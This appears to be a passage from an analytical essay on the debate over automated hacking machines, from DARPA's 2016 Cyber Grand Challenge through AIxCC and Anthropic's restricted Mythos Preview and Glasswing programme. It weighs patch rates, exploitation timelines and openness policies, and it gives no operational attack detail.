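The ForAllSecure team defended the inclusion of attacks in a Reddit Q&A after its win. "If you focus only on defense," it wrote, "you'll find you are always playing catch-up". The team thought that advancing both offense and defense would do more for security. This fits Walker's complaint about flaws unknown to defenders, since somebody has to look for them as an attacker would. The argument supports doing the research, which the EFF also wanted to continue, but it doesn't justify publishing the results. ForAllSecure kept its own machine private.

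The quotation appears in Engadget's *Hacking and AI*, a column by Violet Blue that called the EFF's post "very panicked" and "histrionic". Blue compared the EFF to campaigners against sex robots, and described the Cyber Grand Challenge as "just a glorified bug-finding competition" that DARPA had run within a careful framework. Blue thought no program would deserve the name of AI hacker until around 2050, an estimate that was much too late.

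The column gives a poor idea of what the EFF wrote. Blue quotes the passage about a new Morris worm accurately but stops just before the explanation of why patching might fail to contain it. The worm scenario required only an attacker with a good tool, not a sentient machine. Blue says the EFF argued that researchers must create standards or policies as soon as possible. The EFF did urge researchers to meet soon and draw up their own guidelines, but it rejected halting the research and thought the contest's tools probably needed no extra precautions. Blue also says the EFF asked for "moral and ethical" policies, but in the post those words describe researchers' responsibility to think through the risks.

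Blue's one serious objection was that people with bad intentions don't follow rules. The Slashdot reader had made it too, and the EFF had partly conceded it. The column also includes a more constructive reply from ForAllSecure, which imagined taking a smart fridge "written by some sketchy company" and adding general protections to its compiled software. The same might work for government offices that still run very old code. This wouldn't require help from the manufacturer, which might have lost interest or gone out of business. Someone would still have to install the protected software on the fridge, and the EFF doubted that this was possible for many devices.

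Blue was less reassuring about governments. The contest's potential for warfare was real, Blue wrote, and a digital arms race had begun long ago, so there was no longer any point in discussing how to prevent stockpiles of vulnerabilities. Blue, Walker's most enthusiastic defender, was more pessimistic on this point than Walker, who had hoped that openness would keep the technology on the side of defence.

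## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2016

The EFF and Walker disagreed about what would happen once such machines could handle ordinary software. Walker expected defenders to use them first and fix the flaws they found, but the EFF doubted that the fixes would reach enough devices in time.

### Machines that work on ordinary software

The EFF had said it might worry if a future contest targeted commonplace software, and DARPA later held one. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted flaws, mostly modelled on old ones, in copies of the code. Systems from seven finalist teams then had about 143 hours to find and patch them without human help. According to *SoK*, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language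 models.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Some press reports gave lower percentages because DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 on the day, with 11 patches, and *SoK* later raised the total to 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched.

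So the EFF's condition was met about nine years after its warning. But AIxCC was milder than the 2016 contest in two ways that the EFF had asked about. Its systems worked from source code, whereas the 2016 machines needed only compiled programs. And to prove a vulnerability, AIxCC's systems only had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave, as in the 2015 qualifier. They did not have to take control of the program, and they did not attack one another.

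DARPA took several precautions:

- It kept the planted flaws out of the public versions of the software and promised to report real ones to the maintainers under the Linux Foundation's guidelines, according to DARPA (2025).
- It gave patching three times the weight of finding, where the 2016 final had weighted attack and defence equally.
- It cut the systems off from the internet during rounds, except for approved language models and what they needed to build their software, as the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes.
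- It required teams to get written clearance for any system with a purpose other than finding and fixing flaws, under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024).

None of this was meant to keep the finished tools from people who might misuse them. Under the same rules, finalists had to publish their systems within two weeks of the final, and DARPA might publish them itself if a team failed to. DARPA made this release a condition of taking part, although the EFF had asked researchers to consider what would happen if their code leaked.

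A criminal who downloaded one of these systems would face practical limits. The publication rule exempted commercial products, and about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone running a system as designed therefore needs an account with a company that can refuse service, although they could try to substitute a freely available model. The systems are also designed to run on a large cloud set-up. *SoK* treats that as a barrier for small developers, who are among the people Walker wanted to help.

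General-purpose AI models have since gone beyond what AIxCC required of its systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen standard tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index. On that index the model was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The next version, Mythos 5, was modestly better again.

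Walker's distinction between proofs and exploits offers little comfort with models like these.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

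### Do defenders fix flaws before attackers use them?

Walker's July 2016 claim that misuse would not be feasible holds only if defenders look for flaws first, someone writes a working fix, and the owners of the affected devices install it.

Suppose defenders find every bug before any attacker does. They fix 90% of them, and 70% of devices install each fix. (These numbers are invented.) Then

share still exposed = 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37

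so 37% of device-and-bug pairs stay open to attack. If defenders fixed every bug, the share would fall only to 30%. If every device installed every fix, it would fall to 10%. Better bug-finding changes neither factor. An average also hides how the exposure clusters, since a device that misses one update tends to miss the rest, and the EFF was mainly worried about devices that miss all of them.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from public release and letting selected organisations use it to search important software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic also reported flaws in open-source projects itself. By November 2026 it had 37,966 findings, not all of them confirmed. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of these, and 1,654 of the entries were duplicates. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing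 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats. But if Garrity is even partly right, that supports Walker's assumption that different searchers find the same bugs, and an attacker could be one of those searchers.

However, attackers don't have to look first, because they can start from the patch. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers found hackers were getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit serious flaws. The researchers attributed the growth in attacks during 2026 more to the rapid exploitation of dangerous known flaws than to a flood of zero-days. Rivals in the 2016 contest also saw each patch, but only after its owner had applied it. Outside the contest, publishing a fix alerts attackers to a flaw that remains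 on every device that hasn't installed the fix.

Automatic patches are often wrong in ways that automatic tests miss. In the AIxCC final, 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were invalid. *SoK* also describes an experiment in which Claude Code, a general coding tool, tried to fix the planted flaws. Human experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One patch to an image library removed the flaw but got the colours wrong at the edges.

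Newer models did no better on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of 2026 to fix six complex flaws in real software. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Six flaws chosen for their difficulty can't establish a failure rate for ordinary bugs, but the results suggest that skilled people still need to check the patches.

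People are in short supply, as Glasswing's figures show. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at the start of November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, which would be a fix rate of about 4%.

The true rate is higher. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, or about 12% of those reported. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Anthropic had also added more than 4,600 entries to the ledger since early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a reason to state its point strongly. Even so, 12% is far below the 90% in the example.

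Part of the delay comes before a maintainer learns of a flaw. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had checked only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the checking to volunteers. Of 34 reports that curl's maintainers had published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

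AI has had some success with the delay that most concerned Walker, the time before discovery, and a queue has formed behind it.

Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the AIxCC final that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries (CyberScoop, *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*). Hospitals can't easily switch systems off, and they depend on old specialised devices. Brookings had described this delay in installing patches.

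Attackers are getting quicker. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Most industries take about that long to patch, if O'Neill is right, and hospitals take far longer. But the median covers only flaws that attackers did use, and nearly a quarter of those were under attack by the day of publication, when no patching schedule would have helped. Another firm, Rapid7, found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). In VulnCheck's data, under 40% had started within a month, so the two firms must be counting different things.

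### How much harm has followed

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November. Much of the rise comes from more searching, so it doesn't mean software has become worse.

VulnCheck calculated its 1.4% exploitation figure by dividing the 495 flaws that it first learned were under attack in the first half of 2026 by the number of new flaws published in the same months. Many of the 495 were old, and 55 had been public for more than four years, so 1.4% isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. That share will keep rising for years as attackers exploit more of them. The ratio has halved since late 2023, mainly because the number of published flaws grew so fast. Compared with the previous six months, publications rose 45% and newly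 exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers were therefore using more flaws than before, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in flaws that searchers were finding.

Google's narrower count suggests a faster increase, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Flaws that researchers found with AI don't seem to be especially useful to attackers. VulnCheck traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But the EFF was worried about the flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves. Those enter the statistics only if someone catches them in use, so VulnCheck's count is weak evidence about them.

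There is little evidence that criminals use openly released AI hacking tools. In September 2025 the security firm Check Point reported forum posts by people who claimed to be using HexStrike-AI against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment. HexStrike-AI is a free tool that connects language models to more than 150 security programs, and it didn't come out of DARPA's contests. The posts don't prove that the attacks worked or that they depended on the tool.

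VulnCheck concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" effect so far, and that access to the best models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. It bases the first conclusion on its counts. The second is a forecast, and VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

### What openness has meant in practice

DARPA could be very open in 2016 because the flaws and proofs it published were for programs that nobody used. Publishing a working attack on ordinary software before the fix is ready would put people at risk, and DARPA's next major effort had rules to prevent that.

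Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) was a DARPA programme in which people and machines would look for flaws together. DARPA's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2018) required contractors to protect any result that identified a vulnerability in commercial, government or open-source software, along with everything they learned by trying the tools on military equipment. But the guide expressly left the algorithms uncontrolled, even as working programs. Contractors had to decide for themselves whether export law applied. DARPA thus restricted information about flaws but not the tools for finding them, and AIxCC later made much the same distinction.

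Anthropic guarded both. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a "differential access program", in which the developer gives chosen defenders a dangerous capability before others can have it. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic later widened access and, in October 2026, merged Glasswing with a scheme for verified security professionals into three tiers.

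| Programme | Software searched | The tools | The flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Programs written for DECREE | Most teams kept theirs | DARPA published them |
| CHESS, 2018 | Test programs and real software | DARPA left them uncontrolled | Contractors had to protect real ones |
| AIxCC, 2025 | Open-source software with planted flaws | Finalists had to publish | Maintainers heard about real ones first |
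| Glasswing, 2026 | Widely used software | Anthropic chose who had access | Anthropic reported them privately and listed some in a ledger |

Glasswing is closer to what the EFF asked for than anything DARPA did, because Anthropic judged its own tool dangerous and matched the precautions to the risk. But Anthropic made that judgement on its own, without the agreement among researchers that the EFF had hoped for. It shared Walker's goal of letting defenders fix the bugs first, but thought that publication, which he had expected to achieve that goal, would undermine it.

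Restricting the best models probably does more to keep attackers from exploiting flaws than from finding them. Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE says small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but if small models can do much of the searching, withholding the best one won't stop attackers from looking. Mythos Preview stood out at writing exploits, which defenders need less. They still need some of that ability, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, and false alarms are a large part of the maintainers' burden.

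Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But according to Epoch AI, that comparison holds only for an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version that Glasswing's members received was considerably better at writing exploits.

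### Who took up the contest's ideas

In 2020 the US Defense Department gave ForAllSecure a contract worth up to $45 million to bring Mayhem into use across the armed services. Searching the military's own systems for flaws fits the protective use Walker had described, but Mayhem can also search an adversary's software.

The EFF had expected others to take up the research, and China held its first Robot Hacking Games in 2017, a year after DARPA's final. Dakota Cary of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology traced the series in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), which lists at least seven such contests and describes the Chinese military's growing role in hosting them.

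A rival military learned from a contest that DARPA had held in public, but this counts little against Walker, because the EFF's precautions would not have kept the idea from spreading. Those precautions amounted to stricter handling of the tools, whereas the Chinese organisers could copy the format from DARPA's rules and the press coverage. Most of the finalists' code was never public. Only a secret contest might have kept the idea from spreading, and the EFF hadn't asked for one.
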